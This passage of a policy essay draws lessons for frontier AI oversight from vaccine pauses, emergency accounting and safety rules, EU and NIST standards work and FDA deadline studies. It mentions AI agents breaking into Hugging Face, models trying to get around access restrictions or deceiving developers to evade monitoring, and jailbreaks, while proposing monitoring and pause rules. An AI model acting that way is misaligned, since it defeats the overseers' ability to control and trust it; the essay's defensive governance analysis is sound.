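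The pause was justified because it lasted ten days, gave doctors time to learn the right treatment, and left two other vaccines available. The decision to resume for everyone is harder to defend. The benefits were overwhelming for older women, but comparing the shot with no vaccination made it look better than it was for younger women, who could often get another vaccine without this risk. But the committee's models suggested that limiting the vaccine to people aged 50 and over would prevent 54 to 257 deaths over six months, compared with 586 to 1,435 if it resumed for everyone. In May 2022, the FDA restricted it mainly to adults who couldn't or wouldn't take another Covid-19 vaccine.

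### What the pause did to confidence

Early polls on willingness to get vaccinated after the pause gave mixed results. MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by April 19. In one poll, 40% of respondents said they were more likely to get a Covid-19 vaccine than they had been a month earlier. In another, about half of unvaccinated people said the pause had made them less likely to get any brand of Covid-19 vaccine.

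*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* used two large internet surveys from before, during and after the pause. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people was already rising before the pause and leveled off afterwards. The pause's effect depended on how much people trusted the health authorities.

Researchers cannot cleanly separate the pause's effect on hesitancy from the effects of other events that month. The pause applied nationwide, leaving no unaffected Americans for comparison. The US also opened vaccination to all adults in April. As eager people got their shots, reluctant people made up more of the unvaccinated, so hesitancy in that group would probably have risen anyway. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) used counterfactual survey questions instead, but people are poor judges of what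 they would have thought if events had gone differently.

Europe offers a better comparison because only some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in overall Covid-19 vaccination between countries that paused and those that didn't, although people moved away from AstraZeneca's product. People in the other countries also heard the news, so the comparison could miss effects that crossed borders. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, but most of that increase soon disappeared.

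This evidence suggests that a short, well-explained pause mainly damages the paused product. That is tolerable for public health, but the developer of a paused AI model would bear most of the loss, which gives it good reason to resist pausing, so the decision shouldn't rest with the developer alone.

### Counting uses and finding a comparison

The vaccine method needs a count of the people exposed, a comparison rate, a duty to report harm, and someone with the power to pause. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can count exposures better than any health agency, because every request passes through its systems. It could give an oversight body weekly totals without handing over users' conversations.

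Internal use of a model is harder for outsiders to see. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use produces no user complaints, press coverage or outside research. California requires developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and no one independently verifies the summaries.

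The natural comparison rate is that of the developer's previous model. Suppose that model tried to get around an access restriction once per 100,000 agent tasks. After 300,000 tasks with the new model, reviewers would expect 3 attempts. If they counted 10, the statistic would be about 5.0, as in the vaccine example, and they would have a signal.

They would also have to check whether the developer had improved its monitor, since a better monitor finds more attempts even if the model hasn't changed. The Datalink had this problem in its early trials. Davis writes that an older whooping cough vaccine at first appeared to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement, probably because the health plans had become better at recording seizures. The result reversed once researchers corrected for the trend. An AI body could avoid the problem by running the same monitor on both models in the same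 weeks.

Reports from users and researchers need similar care. CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* reported that the US health department proposed in October 2026 to pay doctors to file VAERS reports. If doctors file more reports as a result, the count will rise even if vaccines are no more harmful. A new program inviting outsiders to submit jailbreaks would likewise raise the number of reported jailbreaks, even if the model were no easier to jailbreak.

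The test is also weaker for deliberate misuse because it assumes that cases occur independently. One criminal can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon and share a working method with others, so reviewers should count separate attackers where they can. For the worst harms, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, one confirmed case should be enough for a pause.

### How soon developers must report

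Three sets of rules now set reporting deadlines for frontier models.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

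California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That period is longer than the entire Johnson & Johnson pause. New York passed its law in December 2025 and amended it heavily in March 2026, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the amendments kept the 72-hour deadline. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

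The EU's Code, which binds only the developers that sign it, has the most sensible reporting deadlines because they depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Vaccine providers must report serious health problems after a Covid-19 shot whether or not they think the vaccine was responsible. California's law mostly covers very serious harm that has already happened. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a "catastrophic risk" means one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured no one.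 It might still have qualified under a clause on models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but lawyers could still be disputing that after the 15-day reporting deadline had passed.

An AI oversight body can't wait for several catastrophes before it acts, so it needs enough reports of lesser events, such as blocked break-ins and working jailbreaks, to compare one model with the next.

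Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. This gives hospitals, banks and ordinary users a way to contribute that most AI reviews lack. They will learn little in return, because the office will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. How to sort the incoming reports was still undecided in November, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

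The California office can't suspend a model, but the European Commission can restrict one. The US government had to adapt export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An oversight body should agree on its pause rule with the developer in advance. For example, the rule might limit the affected feature to vetted users for ten days after a signal while investigators check the cases, with a decision due on the last day. The deadline would prevent a pause from continuing only because a committee couldn't agree.

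### Models that no one can recall

A pause works for a served model because the developer controls every copy. The developer can switch the model off, return customers to the previous version, or add a filter that protects everyone the same day. A pause stops further harm from that model, but it can't retrieve instructions that someone has already saved, just as the vaccine pause couldn't help people who had already had the shot.

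Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, gives up that control. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can remove the files from its website and ask cloud companies to stop offering the model, but private copies keep running. Their owners can retrain them to remove the safeguards and share the result. The developer doesn't know how many times the model is used, so it can't supply the expected number that the sequential test needs. Lawmakers have partly recognized this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memo, under which a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated party had modified.

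Open weights let researchers study a model without permission, and no company or government can take it away overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little danger. But when a release would be the first of its kind, the review beforehand has to provide the protection that monitoring and pausing would provide for a served model. Reviewers should test the model with its safeguards removed and after retraining for harmful tasks, because someone will do both. They should also require stronger evidence before approving it. A doubt that would still allow a served release with close monitoring should be enough to delay publication of the weights.

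Developers can gather some of that evidence by hosting the model themselves first. If they find no incidents of a certain kind in three million agent tasks, the rate is probably below one in a million. (With no cases in *n* independent tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.) This assumes that the monitor would have caught an incident, and developers learn little from it about what people could do with a retrained copy. But a few months of use would expose many ordinary failures while the developer could still fix them for everyone.

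The White House framework of August 2026 therefore leaves out the releases for which prior review matters most. The US government could at least ask American developers to submit frontier models for review before publishing their weights.

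## Emergency standards and shortened consultation

The government could make such a request in a day, but a developer could ignore it. A formal rule or technical standard is harder to ignore but usually takes years to write. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), an American nonprofit whose fire codes many states and cities adopt as law, revises each code every three to five years. A revision takes about two years, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA’s New Regulations for Standards Development*. Anyone can suggest a change. A technical committee then writes a draft, takes public comments, revises the text and votes on it. Members can challenge the result at a meeting, and a council hears appeals before it issues the new edition.

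An emergency procedure saves time by removing some of these steps, shortening them, or postponing them until after the rule takes effect. Removing public comment saves the most time, but then outsiders can't point out a mistake before it does damage. A very short comment period favors organizations with staff ready to respond. If comments come afterwards, people have to live with any mistakes in the meantime.

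### An accounting rule changed in a week

In 2008, banks had to report many of their bonds at fair value, roughly the price they could get at the time. Falling markets therefore reduced the banks' reported profits and capital. In rare circumstances, American rules let banks move such assets into a category where they could ignore temporary price falls. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London whose standards 113 countries then used, was stricter. EU leaders complained that this put European banks at a disadvantage.

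The IASB's trustees suspended its usual procedure, and on October 13, 2008 the board allowed similar transfers without first publishing a draft. The whole process took about one week, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG in The Philippine Star (2008). The European Commission made the change part of EU law on October 15 through *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008).

Banks could backdate the transfers to July 1. Suppose a bank held two bonds for trading, each worth €100 million on that date. By the end of September, one had fallen to €80 million and the other had risen to €105 million. In October the bank could transfer the first bond as of July 1, leave the second where it was, and report a €5 million gain instead of a €15 million loss. It would still have to record a loss on the first bond if there was evidence that the borrower wouldn't pay in full.

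According to evidence given to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008), the board considered an eight-day consultation but dropped the idea under pressure from the EU. It checked its wording with American regulators and the major accounting firms, but investors, who relied on the banks' figures, had no formal say.

Sir David Tweedie, the board's chair, told the committee of "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". The European Commission had legislation ready that would have removed part of the standard. Tweedie said this would have let companies move assets at their original price without disclosing it, whereas the board's version made them publish what they had moved and how it affected their accounts.

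The haste also produced an error. The board meant to stop backdating on November 1, but its wording applied the cutoff only to accounting periods that began on or after that date. A bank whose financial year had started in January could argue that it had until the end of December to backdate. "That is what happens when you do not consult," Tweedie said. The board issued a corrected text in late November, according to IAS Plus' *Revised IAS 39 reclassification amendments* (2008).

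The IASB's concession didn't end the pressure. Two weeks after the change, the European Commission asked the board to act on three more points before banks closed their books for the year. IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008) lists them.

### Which banks used it

Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske (2012), in *Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis*, studied 302 banks in 39 countries. More than a third used the option, which raised their combined profits by €22.7 billion. Almost two-thirds of those banks didn't fully comply with the new disclosure rules. At the banks that fell short, the gap between buying and selling prices for their shares widened, a sign that investors trusted the available information less. The poor compliance weakens Tweedie's defense, because disclosure was the main thing the board had secured by acting itself.

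*Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, a later study of 302 banks, reports that 124 of them used the option in 2008 and that those with the least spare capital were the most likely to do so. Reclassification raised the sample's regulatory capital by about €19.1 billion, compared with €107.8 billion from government support. For a few banks, the gain exceeded 1% of risk-weighted assets, which is a lot for a bank close to its minimum capital requirement.

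The relief didn't last, and it didn't repair the banks that used the option. In the following years, they were in worse financial condition than other banks, especially if they got no government support. The study doesn't claim that the option caused this, and weak banks were more likely to use it in the first place.

The IASB had called its amendment a short-term response, but only the backdating had an end date. In 2009 the option added only €0.5 billion to the banks' capital. The study attributes the drop to the end of backdating, though recovering markets probably contributed. The option itself stayed in the standard until a new standard took its place for most companies in 2018.

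### Fifteen days for comments

The American board had more time, but not much. On March 12, 2009, a U.S. House subcommittee questioned Robert Herz, who chaired the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), about fair value. Herz expected to publish new guidance for comment in early April. The House transcript shows members rejecting that timetable and pointing to three bills that could change the rule instead. Insurance Journal's headline was *Congress Gives U.S. Official 3 Weeks to Revise Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009). FASB voted on April 2, three weeks after the hearing.

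| | International board, 2008 | American board, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Political demand | Early October | March 12 |
| Draft published | None | March 17 |
| Comments closed | No comment period | April 1 |
| Decision | October 13 | April 2 |
| First accounts affected | Backdated to July 1 | Periods ending after March 15, if the company chose |
| Follow-up | Correction in November | Staff review planned for May |

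FASB changed how companies value assets that few people are trading and how they report losses on debt they don't plan to sell. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond, now expects missed payments worth $10, and could sell it for only $60. Previously, once the bank judged the fall to be more than temporary, the whole $40 loss reduced its profit. Under the new rule, only the $10 reduced profit, and the bank reported the other $30 separately. A third change required listed companies to disclose more fair values every quarter instead of once a year.

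Even a 15-day comment period led FASB to change its draft on inactive markets. The draft would have required companies to presume that sales in such markets were distressed, which would have let them disregard many low prices. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, had warned that ignoring relevant sales would reduce transparency. FASB dropped the presumption and added disclosure requirements. The board received more than 600 letters, which Herz said was probably more input than a three-month consultation would have brought.

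It is less clear whom the board listened to on the main question. The CFA Institute, a body of investment professionals, and FASB's own investor advisory committee objected. Herz replied that staff had contacted 40 investors and most agreed with the board, according to *FASB Votes To Issue Final Guidance On Fair Value, OTTI, Disclosures* (2009). The board had chosen whom to call, so outsiders had only Herz's word that the 40 were typical.

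The valuation change had little visible effect on profits. Of 73 large listed American banks, four reported a material effect from adopting it early. Investors may still have welcomed the reforms. According to Columbia Business School, research by Robert Bowen and Urooj Khan found that investors cared more about the harm fair value could do in a crisis than about the timely information it provided. But Bischof and colleagues cite a study that found no unusual rise in the shares of weakly capitalized American banks when FASB acted. The evidence from profits and share prices therefore gives little support for having rushed.

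### Comment periods that nobody can skip

The trustees of the international board later made it harder to repeat the 2008 procedure. Since 2010, their constitution has required 75% of the trustees to agree before the board can shorten a comment period below its normal minimum, and the board can't eliminate the comment period entirely. The usual period is 120 days, but an oversight committee can approve as few as 30 for urgent and narrow changes.

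The IASB used the new rule during the Covid-19 pandemic. On April 24, 2020, it proposed simpler accounting for tenants whose landlords had reduced their rent. With the trustees' approval, it took comments for 14 days, and it issued the final text on May 28, 34 days after the proposal. The relief covered only payments due by June 30, 2021. In early 2021, the board held another 14-day consultation and extended the date by a year.

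That extension shows that a sunset clause can force a board to reopen the question in public and explain why the relief is still needed, even if the measure doesn't end on time. The trustees' rule also works better than FASB's did in 2009. A 15-day consultation met FASB's minimum, so the rule couldn't protect the board from a three-week ultimatum.

### Workplace rules that take effect at once

A 1970 American workplace safety law lets the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue an emergency standard that takes effect on publication if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent rule. The public comments on it, and OSHA is supposed to finish the permanent rule within six months.

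OSHA had used its power to issue emergency standards only nine times by the spring of 2021, most recently in 1983, according to *OSHA Emergency Covid Rule Imminent but Vulnerable* (2021). The 1983 standard covered asbestos. OSHA estimated that it would save 80 lives in six months, but a federal appeals court blocked it, partly because the estimate was too uncertain. Courts had heard challenges to six emergency standards before the autumn of 2021, and only one standard had survived.

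The Covid-19 standards fared no better. OSHA issued an emergency standard for health care workplaces on June 21, 2021. Courts didn't strike it down, but OSHA couldn't finish a permanent version in time and withdrew most of the emergency standard on December 27, as infections were rising sharply again. It abandoned the permanent rule in January 2025.

On November 5, 2021, OSHA issued an emergency standard that required workers at employers with at least 100 staff to get vaccinated or take weekly tests and wear masks. OSHA estimated that this would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked the standard by six votes to three on January 13, 2022, 69 days after publication. *OSHA Emergency Temporary Standards* (2022), from AIHA, an association of workplace health scientists, gives an overview of OSHA's power to issue such standards and its history.

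The majority didn't deny that Covid-19 was dangerous, but it held that Congress had let OSHA regulate only the dangers of work, and that the risk of catching a virus that spreads everywhere was mostly not one of them. OSHA's emergency powers let it skip the comment period but didn't expand what it could regulate. Employers and states that would normally have sent their objections to OSHA took them to court instead.

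By law, OSHA's emergency standards stay in force until a permanent rule replaces them, though people often describe them as lasting six months. Six months is OSHA's deadline for issuing the permanent rule, and the law doesn't specify what happens if OSHA misses it. Nurses' unions sued to keep the health care standard in force and lost.

States with their own workplace agencies had mixed results in turning emergency standards into lasting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022) records that Oregon replaced its emergency standard with a permanent one. Virginia did too, but later revoked it.

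### Two votes on an urgent fire-code change

NFPA also wrote its emergency procedure in advance. Someone who thinks a change to a code can't wait for the next edition can propose a tentative interim amendment. The public can comment on it. At least three-quarters of the technical committee's voting members must support the change on its technical merit, and three-quarters must also agree that it is an emergency. A separate council then reviews the ballot and the comments before deciding whether to issue the amendment.

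On a committee of 24, a change needs 18 votes on its merit and 18 on its urgency to take the fast route. If 22 members support a change but only 15 think it is urgent, it waits for the ordinary revision. Requiring both votes stops members from using the fast route just because it is faster, or from adopting a bad solution because the emergency is real. Neither accounting board had to vote separately on whether its change could wait.

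Even shortened consultation takes weeks or months. NFPA (2023) announced that it would publish a code consultant's 2023 proposal in its May/June newsletter and take comments until July 12. That is much faster than a two-year revision, but an AI evaluator with a one-week access window would have finished long before comments closed.

An interim amendment lapses when the next edition of the code comes out. It automatically becomes a proposal for that edition, so the committee has to consider it again through the full procedure, and it disappears unless people support it a second time.

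NFPA also limits any one interest, such as manufacturers, to a third of a committee's votes. Manufacturers therefore can't pass an emergency amendment alone, but they can still block one, because that takes only a quarter of the votes plus one. An AI body that adopted the three-quarters rule should keep AI developers below a quarter of the seats.

### When haste was worth it

The table compares the four procedures.

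| Procedure | Who could comment beforehand | Who gained from speed | What ended automatically | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASB, 2008 | Some regulators and accounting firms | Banks short of capital | Backdating only | Correction after six weeks |
| FASB, 2009 | Anyone, for 15 days | Banks holding depressed securities | Nothing | Staff review of early users |
| OSHA emergency standard | No formal consultation required | Workers at risk | Nothing | Courts, and comments on a permanent rule |
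| NFPA interim amendment | Anyone, usually for weeks | People exposed to the hazard, if the committee judged well | The amendment, at the next edition | Full revision |

Delay can do real harm. If OSHA's estimate was right, about 1,000 more people died in each month without the vaccine standard. The IASB's change wasn't urgent for the public, but Tweedie defended it on the grounds that refusing would have led the EU to do something worse. Paul Boyle, who headed Britain's Financial Reporting Council, agreed that the alternative was worse.

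That defense is plausible for October 2008, but it would justify giving way to anyone who made a credible enough threat. Russell Picot, who spoke for the banks' side at the hearing and welcomed the change, still wanted a proper fast-track process with some consultation. If the eight-day consultation had been an unbreakable rule, the board could at least have told the Commission that it had no power to go faster.

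The IASB also skipped comments because the amendment relaxed existing requirements and gave some companies short-term relief (*Reclassification of Financial Assets*, 2008). But an emergency power to loosen a rule needs more outside comment than a power to tighten one, because the companies that benefit are already organized and asking for the change, while the people who lose protection may not hear about it in time.

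### Europe's late AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. Companies that follow the standards can more easily show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The work on these standards shows how a large standards committee behaves when it falls behind, although the standards don't cover frontier models as such, which have the separate Code of Practice.

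The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. Its members had few precedents to work from, and many had never drafted a standard. Smith, in *What happened*, blames the committee's delays on the complexity of the work, limited resources, new legal requirements and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

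In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. They asked the committee to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC (2025) set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available. National standards bodies normally vote on a draft when they comment on it, then vote again on the final text. The boards also allowed a standard that passes the first vote to go straight to publication (CMS, *Speed vs Safety*, 2025).

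Skipping the second vote saves months, but then nobody outside the drafting process approves the changes made in response to comments. If the drafters misunderstand an objection or add a new mistake, the national bodies cannot formally reject the result. FASB's changes in 2009 carried the same risk, though a staff review was due within weeks.

MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed the move as soon as the boards announced it. Restricting the drafting to people who were already active also shuts out latecomers, and small companies, unions and consumer groups are the least able to send someone from the start. Drafts in progress are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), so outsiders can't easily check what the small group is doing. A European Ombudsman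 case file shows that a complainant had raised the committee's transparency and its mix of experts with the Commission before the measures.

The boards had reason to hurry because the law's high-risk requirements were then due to apply from August 2026. But lawmakers had chosen that date and could change it. In November 2025, a month after the boards acted, the Commission proposed delaying those requirements. An organization should ask whether a deadline can change before it gives up a safeguard to meet it.

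One draft, on quality management, went out for public comment on October 30, 2025. The target for completing the full set is the end of December 2026. Even if the bodies meet it, they will have finished more than five years after setting up the committee.

### America's "zero drafts"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to save time at the start of the standards process. In March 2025 it announced that it would turn ideas from the public into thorough preliminary texts called "zero drafts", then give these to a standards organization to put through its normal procedure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) says the aim is to speed up the work and broaden participation.

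By late 2026 NIST had delivered one full public draft, a set of templates for documenting AI models and datasets. It published the draft in July, took comments until September 16, and said the next revision might be the final one. Dunietz reports in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that work had begun on two of the four topics NIST originally offered. Besides documentation, the other topic under way was testing and evaluation, which matters more for reviewing releases. NIST had published a detailed outline for it.

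Sixteen months from announcement to first draft is slow for a project meant to save time. But the approach has an advantage over the European one, because people can object to a zero draft before NIST submits it and again during the standards organization's normal procedure.

Commenters have used the early stage to challenge the basic approach. Hugging Face (2025) praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods in a fast-changing field, but objected that the testing outline covered evaluation only in terms of NIST's own framework. It also asked for more varied evaluation teams and a role for reports from the wider community. Such objections are much easier to act on at the outline stage than after national bodies have voted.

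### An emergency rule for an AI oversight body

None of these standards bodies could write a new AI standard in the week before a release, but an oversight body will sometimes need one that quickly. For example, reviewers might discover a jailbreak that none of the pre-agreed release conditions covers and want every developer to test for it before launching anything else.

The body could hold the same two votes as NFPA, both on the day the jailbreak is discovered. It could then take comments for three days before a temporary test requirement starts. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the requirement could start at once and the three-day comment period could follow immediately.

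Three days is too short for hospitals, banks and civil society groups to respond if they hear about the proposal only by chance. The body should therefore recruit a panel of such groups beforehand, publish the list of members and pay them to be available. FASB consulted 40 investors within about two weeks, but it picked them after the dispute had begun. With a published list, critics could see whether the body had consulted the whole panel or only the members likely to agree.

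The temporary requirement should lapse after 60 days, which is slightly longer than the average interval between OpenAI's flagship models. The body could renew it once, after another round of comments, and would then have to put it through the ordinary procedure. Unlike OSHA's law, the rule should state plainly that the requirement ends if the body misses the deadline.

The panel doesn't need to see how the attack works to comment on which products the requirement covers, how long developers get to comply, and what happens to customers if a model fails. The White House had 60 days to write its review framework in the summer of 2026, so it could have held a 15-day public consultation on the unclassified parts.

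Requests to loosen a requirement should go through a slower process. A developer that wants to skip a test to launch on time is in much the same position as the banks in October 2008. The body should never grant such a waiver without public comment, and the waiver should apply only to future releases. If the body backdated waivers, developers could wait for their test results and then ask to drop the tests they had failed.

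## How to tell whether a review has become a rubber stamp

A developer that can't get a test waived may still avoid it if reviewers run out of time and approve the release anyway. On paper, such an approval looks the same as a careful one. Drug regulators and patent offices have made enough decisions under time pressure for researchers to estimate its effects.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

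In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency had to decide on 90% of applications within a fixed time. The limit was 12 months for ordinary drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for high-priority drugs. Missing the target put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, examined whether drugs approved shortly before these deadlines were more dangerous than others. They counted drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. This happened to 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others.

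The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director there, added that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Daniel Carpenter then admitted omitting four or five black box warnings, but said the agency's records were missing "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 as 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

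The correction cut the ratio between the groups from nearly 5 to 3. The new percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings were bound to affect the result. Only 28% of the drugs fell near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority". The two sides probably defined "near" differently.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), a longer follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month deadline existed, a high-priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals didn't bunch in the sixth month. For drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, the odds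 of a new black box warning were 3.27 times as high if approval came in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Advisory committee data suggested that reviewers were cutting short the final discussions, in which they settle a drug's label and risk-management plan.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status and how many similar drugs already existed. But in *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the data and said the analysis had left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written the agency's reply to the 2008 study, so their reanalysis wasn't a neutral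 check.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety events were 1.90 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), but less than half as frequent after reviews shorter than 200 days. So a fast review isn't necessarily bad, perhaps because the clearest cases finish early. A review that still has open questions on its last day is more worrying.

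Unofficial deadlines can also have this effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. In a Cato Institute brief, the same economists suggest spreading approvals more evenly or keeping some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval.

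Together, these studies leave little doubt that deadlines affect when regulators approve drugs. Deadlines probably also make some approvals worse, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office provides a cleaner test because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners who cover the same technology. Examiners spend an average of about 19 hours on an application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts their allotted time by roughly 10% to 15%.

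*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As an examiner's time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner must combine several earlier publications.

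Frakes and Wasserman could largely separate the effect of having less time from other ways a promotion might change an examiner, such as making them more confident, because some pay raises don't reduce the allotted time and promotions don't follow years of experience exactly. The extra patents also seemed weaker than average. After promotions that cut examiners' time, inventors who got an American patent were less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe or Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application.

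The errors leaned toward approval because American law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who can't state a reason for refusing must grant the patent, and a grant needs almost no written explanation. Time pressure pushes reviewers toward the decision that takes the least work. At the FDA that can sometimes be a refusal, since sending an application back also meets the deadline. When an outside evaluator has a week with an AI model, the easiest decision is usually to raise no objection, and the release goes ahead.

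### The FDA's reviews in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) program, which aimed to cut reviews of selected drugs from 10–12 months to 1–2 months. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes how it worked. A drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as meeting an unmet medical need, improving affordability or moving production to the US. The company could submit its application in parts and had closer contact with FDA staff. The review team wrote its own recommendation, a multidisciplinary council discussed it with senior officials, and the FDA center responsible for that type of product made the final decision.

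By November 12, 2026, the FDA had awarded vouchers for 22 drugs. It had approved 12 of them, several at least eight months early, and nine were still in the program. The remaining one is probably bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disorder that makes sunlight painful. The FDA rejected it on February 13 (Bloomberg, *Rare Malady Drug Goes From FDA Priority to Reject in Four Months*).

The main trial of bitopertin had 75 patients and met its goal, but that goal was a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for how patients fare. Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher* reported that the FDA wanted evidence on the patients themselves. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* pointed out that the decision took four months, twice the upper end of the target, and rested on facts that the agency knew when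 it awarded the voucher. The agency missed its own target and turned down a drug that its leaders had singled out, and both are signs that the review was not a rubber stamp, though investors took the decision as bad news for the program.

Many critics objected to how the FDA chose drugs for its voucher program. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) lists complaints that the selection was opaque, that no statute supported the program and that political appointees were doing career reviewers' work. Some critics suspected that companies got vouchers in return for price deals with the Trump administration. At a public hearing in June 2026, companies suggested improvements while several observers criticized the whole program (RAPS, *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*). RAPS reported that Peter Stein, a former head of the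 FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

The agency argues that voucher drugs had to meet the same legal standards as any others and that the usual center still made the final decision. That answers the complaint about formal standards, but the patent evidence shows that reviewers applying the same standard approve more when they have less time.

It is too early to tell whether the fast approvals were worse. Even finding no severe safety problems among 12 drugs would prove little. If 5% of drugs develop such problems, as in the corrected 2008 comparison group, the chance of seeing none among 12 is 54%. At 15%, the rate for drugs approved near a deadline, the chance is still 14%.

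Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the program. According to McGovern's account of that report, the agency has awarded no vouchers since Commissioner Marty Makary left in May, and career scientists again control the timetable for the remaining drugs. The health department says the pilot is continuing. The agency also appears to have stopped publishing its rejection letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). That would be a loss whatever happens to the vouchers, since outsiders could judge the bitopertin decision largely because they could read the letter.

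### Why approval rates mislead

A high approval rate can mean that reviewers approve everything, or that weak cases never reach a final decision. The rate also depends on whether resubmissions are counted. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, which covered new drug applications from 2000 to 2012, found that half were approved when first submitted. Nearly three-quarters were approved when applications that companies later fixed and resubmitted are included.

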